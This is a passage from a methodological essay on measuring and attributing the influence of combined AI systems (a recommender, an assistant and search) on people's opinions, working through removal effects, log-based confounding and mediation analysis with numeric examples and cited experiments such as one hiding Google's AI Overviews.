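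The effect of a combination can also depend on the order in which people meet the sources. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave 278 people a positive or negative AI summary of a product's reviews and a positive or negative set of the reviews themselves, and randomized which came first. The summary had more influence on people who saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. If AI systems behave this way, a single row for "recommender and assistant" is an average over exposure orders, and it could change if people changed which system they used first, even if both systems stayed the same.

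The same participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, although the summaries sometimes influenced their judgments more. This is a reason not to fill the table by asking people what changed their minds.

### Carry-over and spillover

A study would need fewer participants if it gave each person a different combination of systems each month. Each person would then serve as their own comparison, which removes the differences between people that account for much of the 25-point standard deviation. However, the effect of one month's systems lasts into the next, a problem known as carry-over.

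Some effects carry over from one system to the next because they stay in the person's mind. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) compared a feed, a search tool and two versions of an AI chat. The same people tried the feed and the search tool, but separate groups used the two chats. This was because the AI in one version pointed out the user's filter bubble unprompted, and the researchers reasoned that people who had noticed the bubble couldn't go back to being unaware of it.

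The recommender can carry effects over as well, because it learns from what people do. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that spent a week promoting clips in which celebrities urged users to go to sleep. The platform showed the clips to a randomly chosen group between 1 and 5 a.m. That group's late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and stayed higher for weeks after the clips stopped. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm, which had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted and adjusted their feeds after the campaign revealed this.

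If researchers had given these users an assistant the following week, the extra viewing would have looked like an effect of the assistant. A waiting period between conditions may not solve this, because the altered feed can last as long as the platform keeps the data. Gauthier and colleagues' results raise the same problem, since switching off X's algorithm left people following the accounts it had led them to. Switching off a group's recommender measures the effect of losing it, which may be much smaller than the effect of never having had one.

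The condition researchers assign to one person can also affect other people's outcomes, but the calculation of an effect table assumes that it doesn't. In the ranking experiment of D'Ignazi and colleagues, each click changed the order of the stories for later participants. When this happens, each condition needs its own copy of the ranking, and people who share a copy don't count as independent observations. An experiment with 500 people on each of two copies therefore provides much less information than one with 1,000 independent participants.

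### Reading the table from usage logs

Most analysts can't run an experiment and have to work with records of which AI systems each person used. Weitze sets out two assumptions under which such records can replace random assignment.

One assumption is that there are no unmeasured common causes at any step. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who saw the clips must otherwise be like those who didn't. Among people who also have the same history with the clips, those who asked the assistant must otherwise be like those who didn't. With three systems, the same condition must hold for the third. The other assumption, called positivity, is that every kind of person in the data has some chance of being exposed to each combination of systems.

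Personalization can violate the first assumption because a recommender selects clips based on what a person already seems to like. Suppose half the population leans toward road charges and would end the month at 50 with no system, while the other half would end at 30. The average with no system is then 40, as in the running example. The clips move anyone who sees them by 4 points, and the recommender shows them to 80 percent of the first half and 20 percent of the second.

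The people who saw the clips then average (0.8 × 50) + (0.2 × 30) + 4 = 50 points, and the people who didn't see them average (0.2 × 50) + (0.8 × 30) = 34. Subtracting one average from the other gives the clips an effect of 16 points, four times the true figure. An analyst who knows which way each person leaned can compare people who leaned the same way, and finds 54 − 50 = 4 in one half and 34 − 30 = 4 in the other.

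If the algorithm targets the clips more accurately, showing them to everyone who leaned toward charges and nobody who leaned against them, the simple comparison gives 54 − 30 = 24 points. Knowing people's leanings no longer helps, because positivity fails: neither group includes both people who saw the clips and people who didn't.

The two assumptions are therefore hard to satisfy together. To satisfy the first, the analyst should account for everything that the algorithm used to choose the clips. But if the algorithm follows fixed rules, people who are identical in all these respects see the same clips, so the analyst can't compare people who saw different ones. The analyst needs some variation in recommendations that is unrelated to the person. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* describes a model of viewing that relies on such variation, and uses a randomized experiment on Netflix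 to check that the model identified the recommendations' effect correctly. An analyst who can't run such a check should be quite suspicious of estimates from logs.

Similar problems affect the assistant and search, where the person selects the exposure. Someone newly curious about road charges may search for them, ask a chatbot and linger over a clip in one evening. Curiosity is then a common cause of all three exposures and perhaps of the change in opinion, but logs rarely record it.

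No single company's log covers the whole table. The recommender's owner knows which clips a person watched, but usually not what the person asked another company's assistant. Suppose the owner runs a perfect experiment on its own feed, and half of the people in each group use the assistant. If the feed's effect is 4 points without the assistant and 10 points with it, the experiment will find the average, 7 points. The owner can't separate the two effects without knowing who used the assistant, and the average will rise if the assistant becomes more popular, even if the feed stays the same.

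Outside researchers are even more limited. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how closed platforms restrict access to people's exposure histories and prevent outsiders from changing the ranking. Platforms run large experiments themselves but rarely disclose them. The paper proposes experimenting on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and test their own feeds. Such experiments could vary the recommender in a factorial design. To cover the other systems, researchers would have to recruit people willing to share their activity across companies, as Gholami and colleagues did with 308 Chrome users. A panel of that size can describe habits but is far too small to measure interactions between systems.

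### From group averages to one person

A court with one plaintiff wants to know whether that person would have acted differently without the systems. This can't be determined from average effects, even perfectly measured ones. An average effect of 6 points could mean that everyone moves by 6 points, or that 30 percent of people move by 20 and the rest don't move. Greenland and Robins faced this difficulty with a single patient, and Weitze avoids it by dividing average effects instead.

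Group data can still set limits on the probability that the systems were necessary for a person's action. In the petition example, 10 percent of people sign with neither the recommender nor the assistant, and 36 percent sign with both. Suppose these rates come from a randomized experiment, and call having both systems "exposure". The probability that exposure was necessary is the probability that a randomly chosen signer from the exposed group would not have signed without exposure.

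Out of every 100 people, let *a* be the number who would sign either way, *b* the number who would sign only if exposed, and *c* the number who would sign only if not exposed. The remaining people never sign. Random assignment makes the mix the same in both groups, apart from chance, so

*a* + *b* = 36 and *a* + *c* = 10.

The probability of necessity is *b*/36. The second equation means that *a* is at most 10, so *b* is at least 26 and the probability is at least 26/36 ≈ 0.72. If *a* is zero, *b* is 36 and the probability is 1. Exposure would then have to deter all ten people who would otherwise have signed, which is odd but consistent with the data.

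If *p*₁ is the rate with exposure and *p*₀ the rate without it, the probability of necessity lies between (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁, or zero if that is negative, and (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁, or 1 if that is more than 1. A bigger experiment doesn't narrow this range, because the calculation already treats both rates as exact. The range does narrow if we assume that exposure never deters anyone from signing. Then *c* is zero, *a* is 10, and the probability is exactly 0.72.

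The lower limit is above one half whenever exposure more than doubles the signing rate. This matters in civil cases, which are usually decided on whether something is more likely than not. But the limit applies to a signer about whom the court knows nothing else, and more information can change it. Xu and colleagues found that summaries stressing benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people less familiar with the issue. Suppose that exposure raises the signing rate from 10 to 52 percent among people new to road charges and from 10 to 20 percent among people who know the subject. If the two groups are equally large, the overall rates are still 10 and 36 percent. But a plaintiff usually belongs to one group or the other, and the lower limit is 0.81 for a newcomer and 0.50 for someone who knows the subject.

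The limits are less helpful for identifying which system was necessary. With either system alone, 20 percent of people sign. If we again assume that no system ever puts anyone off, 16 of the 36 signers would not have signed without the assistant, and 16 would not have signed without the recommender. These could be the same 16 people, each of whom needed both systems. Or the two sets could share as few as 6 people, since 26 signers would not have signed if both systems had been absent, and 16 + 16 − 26 = 6. Any overlap from 6 to 16 people produces the same signing rates in all four groups.

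## Removing one system at a time

The most direct way to find out what a system contributes is to take it away and see what changes. A removal effect is the change in outcome when one system goes and the rest remain. For a system *i* on the list *N*, the formula is

removal effect of *i* = v(*N*) − v(*N* without *i*).

In the running example, the person ends the month at 60 with all three systems and at 48 with only the assistant and search. The recommender's removal effect is therefore 12 points, or v(RAS) − v(AS) = 20 − 8 in the effect table. The assistant's is 20 − 6 = 14, and search's is 20 − 16 = 4.

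Researchers need fewer groups to measure removal effects than to fill in a full effect table. They need one group with every system and, for each system, one group with all the others. That makes four groups instead of eight for three systems, and six instead of 32 for five. The removal effects usually don't add up to the combined effect of all the systems, but researchers can't measure the combined effect or check the sum unless they also have a group with no systems.

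### Why the removal effects add up to 30

| System | Effect alone | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender | 4 | 12 |
| Assistant | 6 | 14 |
| Search | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 30 |

The removal effects total 30 points, although there are only 20 to explain, because interactions are counted more than once. Removing either the recommender or the assistant eliminates the 6-point interaction between them, so it counts twice. Removing any of the three systems eliminates the 2-point interaction among all three, so it counts three times. The other 12 points count once, so the total is 12 + (2 × 6) + (3 × 2) = 30.

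The separate effects, those of each system acting alone, leave out the interactions and so total only 12. The combined effect counts each interaction once and falls between that total and the sum of the removal effects. When every interaction term is negative, the separate effects add up to more than the combined effect, and the removal effects add up to less.

In the extreme case, both removal effects are 0. Suppose that the recommender and the assistant present the same argument for road charges, and that meeting it once moves a person 10 points while meeting it again adds nothing. Removing only the recommender changes nothing, because the assistant still presents the argument, and removing only the assistant changes nothing for the same reason. Removing both systems, however, would eliminate the whole 10 points.

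Each company could then truthfully tell a court that withdrawing its own product would have made no difference. If the court treated each product's removal effect as its share of the credit, it would have to conclude that nothing caused the change.

Epstein and colleagues' experiment with three simulated platforms may show a partial version of this. The last platform added 0.36 points on average, and each platform was equally likely to come last, so the average removal effect was 0.36 points. The three removal effects add up to about 1.1 points, less than half of the combined effect of 2.27.

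### Why rescaling doesn't help

An analyst who needs shares that add up to the total change might scale down the removal effects proportionally. Multiplying each by 20/30 gives the recommender 8 points, the assistant 9⅓ and search 2⅔, which add up to 20.

But the effect of removing the recommender is still 12 points, not 8. Adding the recommender doesn't have an effect of 8 either, since it adds 4 points alone, 10 when added to the assistant, 4 when added to search and 12 when added to both. No experiment on these systems would find an effect of 8, except by chance. The same is true of the other two rescaled figures. Rescaling turns three causal effects into shares of credit, and the analyst would have to defend that way of sharing credit on other grounds.

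The rule is hard to defend when causes are duplicated. Suppose search is added to the duplicated pair above and contributes 2 points whatever else is present. The combined effect is then 12 points, and the removal effects are 0 for the recommender, 0 for the assistant and 2 for search. To make these add up to 12, the rule multiplies them all by 6, which gives search all 12 points and the other two systems nothing. Without search, both removal effects are 0, and no multiplier can make them add up to 10.

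Rescaling is also unreliable when the removal effects are merely close to zero. If the assistant alone moves the person 9.9 points instead of 10, the recommender's removal effect is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 and the assistant's is still 0. Rescaling then assigns all 10 points to the recommender because of a 0.1-point difference. In an experiment with 500 people per group, the standard error of such a comparison is about 1.6 points, so which company got the blame would depend largely on chance.

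### What else changes when a system goes

So far, "the rest remain" has meant only that the other systems stay available, though the person may use them differently. In an earlier version of the running example, the recommender's clips moved people 4 points directly and raised the share who asked the assistant about road charges from 30 to 60 percent. Each conversation with the assistant moved a person 20 points. The recommender and the assistant together therefore produce 4 + (0.60 × 20) = 16 points, leaving out search. The effect of removing the recommender depends on how many people still ask the assistant.

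| After the recommender goes | Share who ask | Points left | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ask as often as before | 60% | 12 | 4 |
| People ask only as often as they would without clips | 30% | 6 | 10 |
| People spend some of the freed time with the assistant | 45% | 9 | 7 |

To produce the first row, researchers would have to get people to ask the questions that the clips prompted, but without showing them the clips. Simply withdrawing the recommender would produce something like the second or third row.

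Advertising researchers make a similar distinction. *A Graphical Point Process Framework for Understanding Removal Effects in Multi-Touch Attribution* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models a customer's path to a purchase as a series of timed events, such as getting an email ad, seeing an ad on social media, searching for the product, clicking on a search ad and buying. The direct removal effect of the email is the relative change in the rate of purchase if the email is removed but everything else on the path still happens. The total removal effect also accounts for the chance that the customer would never have searched without the email.

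Tao and colleagues define the total effect to include the loss of later steps that the customer would have initiated, as in the second row of the table. People who lose an AI system may also start doing something new, as in the third row, so an analyst has to allow for gains as well as losses.

The other systems can adjust too. If people who lose the assistant search more, their new clicks may change what the recommender shows them. A competitor may also offer a replacement for the assistant. The removal effect could therefore differ between a week and a year after the withdrawal, so an analyst should report how long the systems and the people had to adjust.

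### Hiding Google's AI summaries

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) removed AI Overviews from people's everyday searches and let them respond however they liked. AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google usually places above its search results. The 1,065 US participants installed a browser extension and earned a bonus for keeping it for two weeks. For 396 of them, Google looked the same as usual. For another 374, the extension hid any overview and moved the results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface, whenever they searched.

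The trade publication PPC Land reports the figures from the latest revision, dated June 2026. About 41 percent of searches triggered an overview, including those where the extension hid it. On these searches, people made an average of 0.37 clicks to outside websites, not counting ads, when they saw the overview and 0.62 when they didn't. (The April draft had 0.38 and 0.61.) The share of searches without any such click was 73 percent with the overview and 54 percent without it. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected, since the extension changed nothing there.

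By the formula above, the overview's removal effect on clicks is 0.37 − 0.62 = −0.25 per search. This includes the effect of the ordinary results moving up the page when the overview is hidden. Hiding the overview increased clicks most on the top-ranked result, and made no detectable difference when the overview would have appeared lower down. Part of the effect may therefore come from the overview's position rather than its text. The experiment can't separate these effects because Google chooses the position.

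Hiding the overviews drew little attention, and over 95 percent of people in the two main groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when a feature disappears unannounced. If Google publicly withdrew the overviews, some people might deliberately switch to a chatbot. Hiding the overviews had no detectable effect on how often people searched, but the estimate is imprecise. In the April draft, people made about 98 searches in two weeks, and the 95 percent interval for the change runs from roughly 22 fewer to 12 more.

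Many more people in the AI Mode group than in the other groups uninstalled the extension or got around it, some by installing other extensions that forced Google back to a plain list of links. Those who stayed made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the usual-Google group across all searches. Agarwal and Sen treat this comparison as exploratory. The people who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to leave, so those who remained were no longer comparable with the other groups.

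After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the two main groups. Sen says in Seufert's podcast interview, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that about 60 percent of participants had kept the extension. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*, clicks fell among people who got the overviews back and rose among people who lost them. The effect on clicks therefore seems to appear and reverse quickly. In the experiment on X, by contrast, switching the algorithm off had almost no effect.

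### What the extra clicks say about beliefs

Agarwal and Sen measured browsing and search experience but didn't ask people what they thought about the subjects they had searched for, so the experiment provides no removal effect on belief. The preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), lists outcomes such as clicks, scrolling and time spent on pages. The final survey covered satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information, how easy it was to find, and attitudes to AI tools. Hiding the overviews made no measurable difference to any of the survey measures.

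It does show that such an effect would have two parts. A person who loses an overview misses whatever its text would have contributed, but also visits more websites, which may influence them too. Suppose someone makes 20 searches about a road charge that would each trigger an overview. At 0.25 extra clicks per search, hiding the overviews leads to five more website visits. If the overviews would have moved the person 3 points toward supporting the charge, and the effects add up, the overviews' removal effect also depends on how much the five extra visits would change the person's view.

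| Influence of the five extra visits | Removal effect of the overviews |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 1 point toward the charge | 2 |
| 1 point against the charge | 4 |
| 4 points toward the charge | −1 |

In the last row, removing the overviews makes the person more supportive, because the person then visits the websites, which are more persuasive than the summaries. The click data don't show which row is right, or even whether the effect is positive.

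The extra visits may influence what people believe or do. Search Engine Journal reports that people in both groups returned to the results page after about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab. About 18 percent of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction, and time on the site was similar in both groups. People seem to have been about as engaged during the extra visits as during the others, although they can spend time on a page without changing their minds.

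Xu and colleagues' experiment measured the influence of a summary's text on opinions, which is missing here. Participants could not click on the results, so the experiment corresponds to the first row of the table. To estimate the full removal effect on belief, researchers would have to hide overviews during ordinary browsing and ask people about the topics before and after. Agarwal and Sen's design could feasibly be extended to do this, but each person searches for so many different things that the researchers would probably need to choose a few topics in advance.

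### Deleting a channel from a model

Advertising analysts often have logs of customers' paths but no experimental data. They can fit a Markov chain to these logs, a model made up of states and the probabilities of moving between them. Each advertising channel is a state, and each path ends in either a purchase or a "null" state (no purchase). In a bachelor's thesis on attribution, Nieuwkerk traces the use of these models for customer paths to a 2010 paper by Archak, Mirrokni and Muthukrishnan.

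To calculate a removal effect, the analyst deletes a channel from the fitted model and works out the new probability of a purchase. Vermorel, in notes on attribution, gives the formula as

1 − P(purchase without the channel) / P(purchase with all channels).

The same calculation works for AI systems and the petition. Suppose that 100 people follow these paths:

- 60 start with the recommender. Of these, 30 go on to the assistant and 30 leave.
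- 40 start with search. Of these, 20 go on to the assistant and 20 leave.
- Of the 50 who reach the assistant, 20 sign the petition.

The model gives everyone who reaches the assistant a 40 percent chance of signing. The usual way to delete a channel, as in the online text *Attribution Models*, is to send every path through it to the null state. Deleting the recommender leaves only the 20 people who come from search. Of these, 8 sign, instead of the original 20 signers, so the recommender's removal effect is 1 − 8/20 = 60 percent. Search's removal effect is 40 percent, and the assistant's is 100 percent because nobody signs without it. These add up to 200 percent because a signature that needs two systems counts toward both, which is also why the removal effects in the running example add up to 30 points.

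Vermorel describes a different convention, in which people who would have used the deleted channel take other paths. If all 60 people who started with the recommender started with search instead and then behaved like the other searchers, 50 people would still reach the assistant and 20 would still sign. The recommender's removal effect would be 0 instead of 60 percent. The two figures come from the same logs but differ because they assume different things about what people would do without the recommender. These logs can't be used to test either assumption because the recommender was available the whole time.

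Sending people to the null state can match a real intervention. Suppose the only link to the petition is in the assistant's answers, and people can open the assistant only from a button under each clip or beside the search results. If the company removes the button under the clips, the people who would have pressed it can't sign by that route. The deletion gives the right answer as long as they don't search instead and those who already search behave as before. These conditions are much less plausible for an ordinary feed. Some people would sign a petition without any AI system, as 10 percent did in the earlier petition example, but this model attributes every signature to the systems on the path.

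The model also applies the same signing rate to everyone who reaches the assistant, regardless of how they got there. Suppose that 15 of the 30 people who came from the clips signed, but only 5 of the 20 who came from search. The overall rate at the assistant is still 40 percent, so the model predicts 8 signatures without the recommender. If the searchers behaved as before, there would be 5 signatures, and the removal effect would be 75 percent instead of 60. Models whose probabilities depend on more of the path can account for this difference, but they can't show whether the clips made people easier to persuade or merely attracted people who already wanted to sign.

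Comparisons based on logs are not always misleading. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an observational study, found that people clicked on a result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. These are different kinds of searches, because Google decides which ones get an overview. In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, the same sort of comparison within the usual-Google group gives 0.38 outside clicks per search with an overview and 0.63 per search without one, a difference of 40 percent. The randomized comparison gave 38 percent. Without the experiment, nobody could have known that the simple comparison was nearly right.

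### A good answer to a narrower question

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that comparing the world with and without an agent gives misleading results when several agents are involved. Tao and colleagues report that *Shapley Meets Uniform* (Singal, Besbes and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar objection in advertising, finding little theoretical justification for assigning credit by removal. Both objections are fair when someone wants to divide credit, because the credits assigned by removal may not add up to the total change. They can sum to 30 points when the total is 20, or to zero when it is 10.

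But removal effects don't have to add up to the total change if the question is whether to withdraw one system. A regulator who could switch off the recommender, and expected the assistant and search to stay, would want to know that the person's rating would fall by 12 points. The assistant's removal effect of 14 points would be irrelevant, and rescaling the 12 to 8 would make the forecast wrong. Even a removal effect of 0 is useful here, because it means that switching off that system alone wouldn't change the rating.

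Regulators would be wrong to add these figures to predict the effect of withdrawing both systems. Withdrawing both the recommender and the assistant would lower the rating from 60 to 42, which is 18 points rather than 12 + 14 = 26. Each system's removal effect also changes once the other is withdrawn. Without the recommender, the assistant's removal effect falls from 14 points to 6. If the two systems are duplicated causes, the effect rises instead, from 0 while the other system is running to 10 points once it is gone. A regulator who tested these systems separately would find no reason to withdraw either, and the 10-point effect would continue. To find it, the regulator would have to test removing both at once.

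## Tracing influence that passes from one system to another

Removing a recommender takes away both its clips and the questions those clips would have prompted the person to ask an assistant. A removal effect combines these losses in one number. Mediation analysis tries to separate them by dividing the recommender's effect into a part that reaches the outcome directly and a part that passes through an intermediate step, here a conversation with the assistant.

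### A clip that leads to a question

Suppose that the person in the running example would never think to ask the assistant about road charges until a recommended clip raises the subject. The assistant is available all month, and search plays no part yet. The person's final rating depends on whether they see the clips and whether they ask:

| | Doesn't ask | Asks |
|---|---|---|
| No clips | 40 | 46 |
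| Clips | 44 | 56 |

These ratings give the same effects as before (0, 4, 6 and 16 points), but "the assistant" now means using the assistant rather than having access to it. The rating of 46 is hypothetical for this person, who would ask the assistant without seeing the clips only if somebody told them to.

Let Y(*r*, *a*) be the rating, where *r* is 1 if the person sees the clips and *a* is 1 if they ask the assistant. Let A(*r*) be what the person does about asking when left alone. This person asks after the clips and not otherwise, so A(1) = 1 and A(0) = 0. The total effect of the clips is then

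Y(1, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0)) = 56 − 40 = 16 points.

The controlled direct effect is the effect of the clips when somebody fixes whether the person asks:

Y(1, *a*) − Y(0, *a*).

It is 44 − 40 = 4 points if the person can't ask and 56 − 46 = 10 points if the person has to ask. An experiment can measure the first figure by blocking the assistant for everyone and the second by making everyone use it.

The natural direct effect lets people behave as they would have without the clips:

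Y(1, A(0)) − Y(0, A(0)) = 44 − 40 = 4 points.

The natural indirect effect is what the hand-off adds. The clips stay in place, and only the asking changes, from what it would have been without them to what it is with them:

Y(1, A(1)) − Y(1, A(0)) = 56 − 44 = 12 points.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 16 because the middle term, Y(1, A(0)), cancels out.

The analyst can also change the asking before adding the clips, which takes the rating from 40 to 46 and then to 56. The indirect effect is then Y(0, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0)) = 6 points, and the direct effect is Y(1, A(1)) − Y(0, A(1)) = 10 points. So the same 16 points divide into 4 direct and 12 indirect if the clips are added first, or 10 direct and 6 indirect if the asking changes first.

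An analyst can't mix the two versions, because adding the smaller figures (4 + 6 = 10 points) omits the interaction and adding the larger ones (10 + 12 = 22) counts it twice. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, describe the choice between the versions as "somewhat arbitrary" in many contexts, because it only determines whether the interaction counts as direct or indirect.

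### Splitting the effect four ways

VanderWeele proposed reporting the interaction separately instead of forcing it into one side or the other. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, set out the formulas for his four-way decomposition. The calculation starts with the interaction between the clips and the asking:

*I* = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0) = 56 − 44 − 46 + 40 = 6.

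| Part | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect, without asking | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 4 |
| Reference interaction | *I* × A(0) | 0 |
| Mediated interaction | *I* × [A(1) − A(0)] | 6 |
| Pure indirect effect | [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] × [A(1) − A(0)] | 6 |

The reference interaction is zero because this person wouldn't have asked without the clips. For someone who would have asked anyway, the whole 6-point interaction would be reference interaction, and both parts that involve mediation would be zero.

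Both 6-point parts depend on the clips prompting the question. For the pure indirect effect, that is all the clips do, so the answer would have had the same effect if a friend had suggested asking. The mediated interaction also depends on the clips making the answer more convincing.

*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) illustrates the idea with clownfish, which are all born male. One male turns female and then needs a male to produce offspring. Males are therefore the cause of the female, and they must still be present for her to have any effect. The paper contrasts conditions such as acid reflux, where the damage heals unless the cause persists, with high exposure to radiation, where the damage can lead to infertility long after the exposure has ended.

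Whether to count mediated interaction as part of the indirect effect matters more when that interaction is large. In *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, Mutlu, Swanson and colleagues (2018) followed 9,109 people in Rotterdam for an average of 12.5 years. They estimated how much of smoking's effect on strokes came from its widening of small veins, which they measured in photographs of the retina. They divided the effect into 77 percent controlled direct effect, 4 percent reference interaction, 15 percent mediated interaction and 4 percent pure indirect effect. The share that passes through the veins is therefore 19 percent if mediated interaction counts as indirect and 4 percent if it doesn't.

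For AI systems, the four parts can also distinguish explanations that produce the same effect table. In each column below, the clips directly move people 4 points on average, and all conversations within a condition have the same effect.

| | More people ask | Answers persuade more | Some of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who ask, without and with clips | 30%, 60% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 40% |
| Points per conversation, without and with clips | 20, 20 | 20, 40 | 20, 30 |
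| Controlled direct effect | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reference interaction | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Mediated interaction | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | 6 | 0 | 2 |

An eligibility experiment would find the same 4, 6 and 16 points in all three cases, so the recommender adds 10 points when the assistant is available. But the hand-off accounts for 6 of those 10 points in the left-hand column and none in the middle one.

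Records of who asked the assistant would distinguish these cases, because dividing the assistant's effect by the share of people who asked gives the effect in points per conversation. This works only if people who asked because of the clips respond like those who would have asked anyway, which may well be false.

### From paths to systems

Mediation analysis divides the effect of one cause among the paths it takes. It doesn't determine which system to credit for an effect that passes through both. For the person who asks only because of the clips, the four points of direct effect clearly belong to the recommender, but the other 12 could be credited to either system.

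| Rule | Recommender | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the system that started the chain | 16 | 0 |
| Credit the system that completed it | 4 | 12 |
| Split the mediated interaction from the pure indirect effect | 10 | 6 |

The argument for crediting the recommender is that without the clip, this person would never have asked the assistant about road charges, even though it was available all month. But the assistant's answer is what persuaded them, which is the argument for crediting the assistant. The clip might instead have led to a balanced answer or one against the charge, and the recommender had no control over which answer the person got.

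The last row gives the recommender the 6 points that arise only if its clips make the answer more convincing, and gives the assistant the 6 points that its answer would have produced for any reader. This division is still a rule about credit, though it may seem like a natural compromise. One could just as well give the assistant the mediated interaction and the recommender the pure indirect effect, which also produces a split of 10 and 6.

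Removing the recommender lowers this person's rating by 16 points, and removing the assistant lowers it by 12. These removal effects count the same 12 points twice, so they don't settle how to divide the change between the two systems.

A company that wants to reduce its recommender's influence can still use the paths to decide what to change. If most of the effect is direct, the company would have to change the clips, but if most is indirect, it might instead change where the clips lead, for example by removing a button that opens the assistant. Blocking that route would eliminate 12 of this person's 16 points.

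### Outcomes that no experiment observes

The natural effects depend on Y(1, A(0)), the rating of a person who sees the clips but asks only if they would have asked without them. Statisticians call this a cross-world quantity because it combines an outcome in the world with the clips and a decision in the world without them. Researchers who show someone the clips can observe whether that person asks, but not whether they would have asked without them.

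Randomizing the asking as well doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that half of a large group would ask the assistant without the clips, and everyone asks after seeing them. Researchers run every experiment they can think of and learn the following:

- Without the clips, asking moves everyone 6 points, so the group moves 3 points on average when left alone.
- With the clips and no assistant, everyone moves 4 points.
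- With the clips and the assistant, half the people move 24 points and half move 8, for an average of 16.

The total effect of the clips is 16 − 3 = 13 points. To divide it, the researchers need to know how far the group would move if everyone saw the clips but the only people who asked were those who would have asked without seeing them. That depends on which people move 24 points.

| Who moves 24 points | Average for Y(1, A(0)) | Direct | Indirect |
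|---|---|---|---|
| Those who would have asked anyway | (24 + 4)/2 = 14 | 11 | 2 |
| An equal share of both groups | (16 + 4)/2 = 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Those who asked because of the clips | (8 + 4)/2 = 6 | 3 | 10 |

Every row fits all the experimental results exactly, so adding participants wouldn't help choose between them. Observing the same people for a month without the clips and then a month with them would help only if their habits stayed the same and the first month had no lasting effect on them. Researchers could use a questionnaire beforehand to predict fairly well who would ask even without the clips, and the better the prediction, the narrower the range of possible answers.

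In practice, analysts usually assume the middle row, at least among people with the same recorded characteristics. Mutlu and colleagues list the four conditions that they needed to estimate the four parts. Applied to the clips, they are:

- No unmeasured factor affects both who sees the clips and how people's opinions change.
- No unmeasured factor affects both who sees the clips and who asks the assistant.
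- No unmeasured factor affects both who asks and how people's opinions change.
- The clips don't affect any common cause of asking and opinion change.

Assigning the clips at random satisfies the two conditions about who sees them. The condition about who asks still fails if curious people ask more questions and are also easier to persuade. The last condition fails if the clips make people angry about traffic, and the anger leads them both to ask the assistant and to change their minds. Measuring the anger isn't enough, because the anger is itself an effect of the clips.

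Mutlu and colleagues had to assume that smoking did not affect any of the health measures they adjusted for. One of these was the white blood cell count, which averaged 7.8 among current smokers and 6.3 among people who had never smoked. This difference gives some reason to doubt the assumption, though it doesn't disprove it.

The controlled direct effect requires much weaker assumptions. An experiment that randomizes both who sees the clips and who asks the assistant can measure it without assuming anything about what people would have done in other circumstances. The analyst can then estimate what the clips do when the assistant is off or when everyone uses it, but can't divide the total effect into natural direct and indirect parts.

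### A field experiment with book recommendations

Li, Grahl and Hinz (2022) applied mediation analysis to a working recommender in *How Do Recommender Systems Lead to Consumer Purchases?* In a randomized field experiment on an online book retailer's website, personalized recommendations raised customers' propensity to buy by 12.4 percent and the value of their baskets by 1.7 percent.

The intermediate step was the set of books a customer considered. Recommendations increased both the number of books in this set and how much customers engaged with each one. Li and colleagues found that these changes accounted for much of the effect on purchases, and that the number of books mattered considerably more than the engagement with each.

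This result suggests that the recommender works mostly by getting customers to consider more books, but the evidence for this path is weaker than the evidence for the 12.4 percent. Randomizing the recommendations doesn't randomize how many books a customer looks at, and someone who came to the site ready to buy may both look at more books and buy more. Considering books is also a step in the customer's own shopping, not a second AI system. To study a hand-off between AI systems in the same way, researchers would need to randomize the recommender and record what people then did with the assistant, which another company may well own.

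### When the assistant leads on to search

Search can now return to the example. Suppose that the clips prompt the person to ask the assistant, and the person then searches to check what the assistant said. With two intermediate steps, the clips could in principle influence the person's opinion by four paths:

- Directly.
- Through the assistant alone.
- Through search alone.
- Through the assistant and then search.

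The effect that travels along one of these paths is a path-specific effect. Its size can depend on which of the other three paths are already open, so every path-specific effect has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Daniel and colleagues point out that choosing one version for each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums, of which 24 equal the total effect, one for each of the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 orders in which an analyst could open the four paths. If the assistant never influenced searching, there would be three paths, and 6 sums would equal the total effect.

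In the running example, the path through search alone is empty because this person searches only after asking the assistant. That reduces the 24 decompositions of the 20-point effect to four different answers:

| Direct | Through the assistant alone | Through the assistant and then search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 |

The top row comes from opening the direct path first (0 to 4 points), then the path through the assistant (4 to 16), then the path that continues to search (16 to 20). The bottom row comes from opening them in the opposite order, which raises the effect from 0 to 2, then to 8, then to 20 points. The direct effect is three times as large in the bottom row as in the top one, though the person and the systems are the same.

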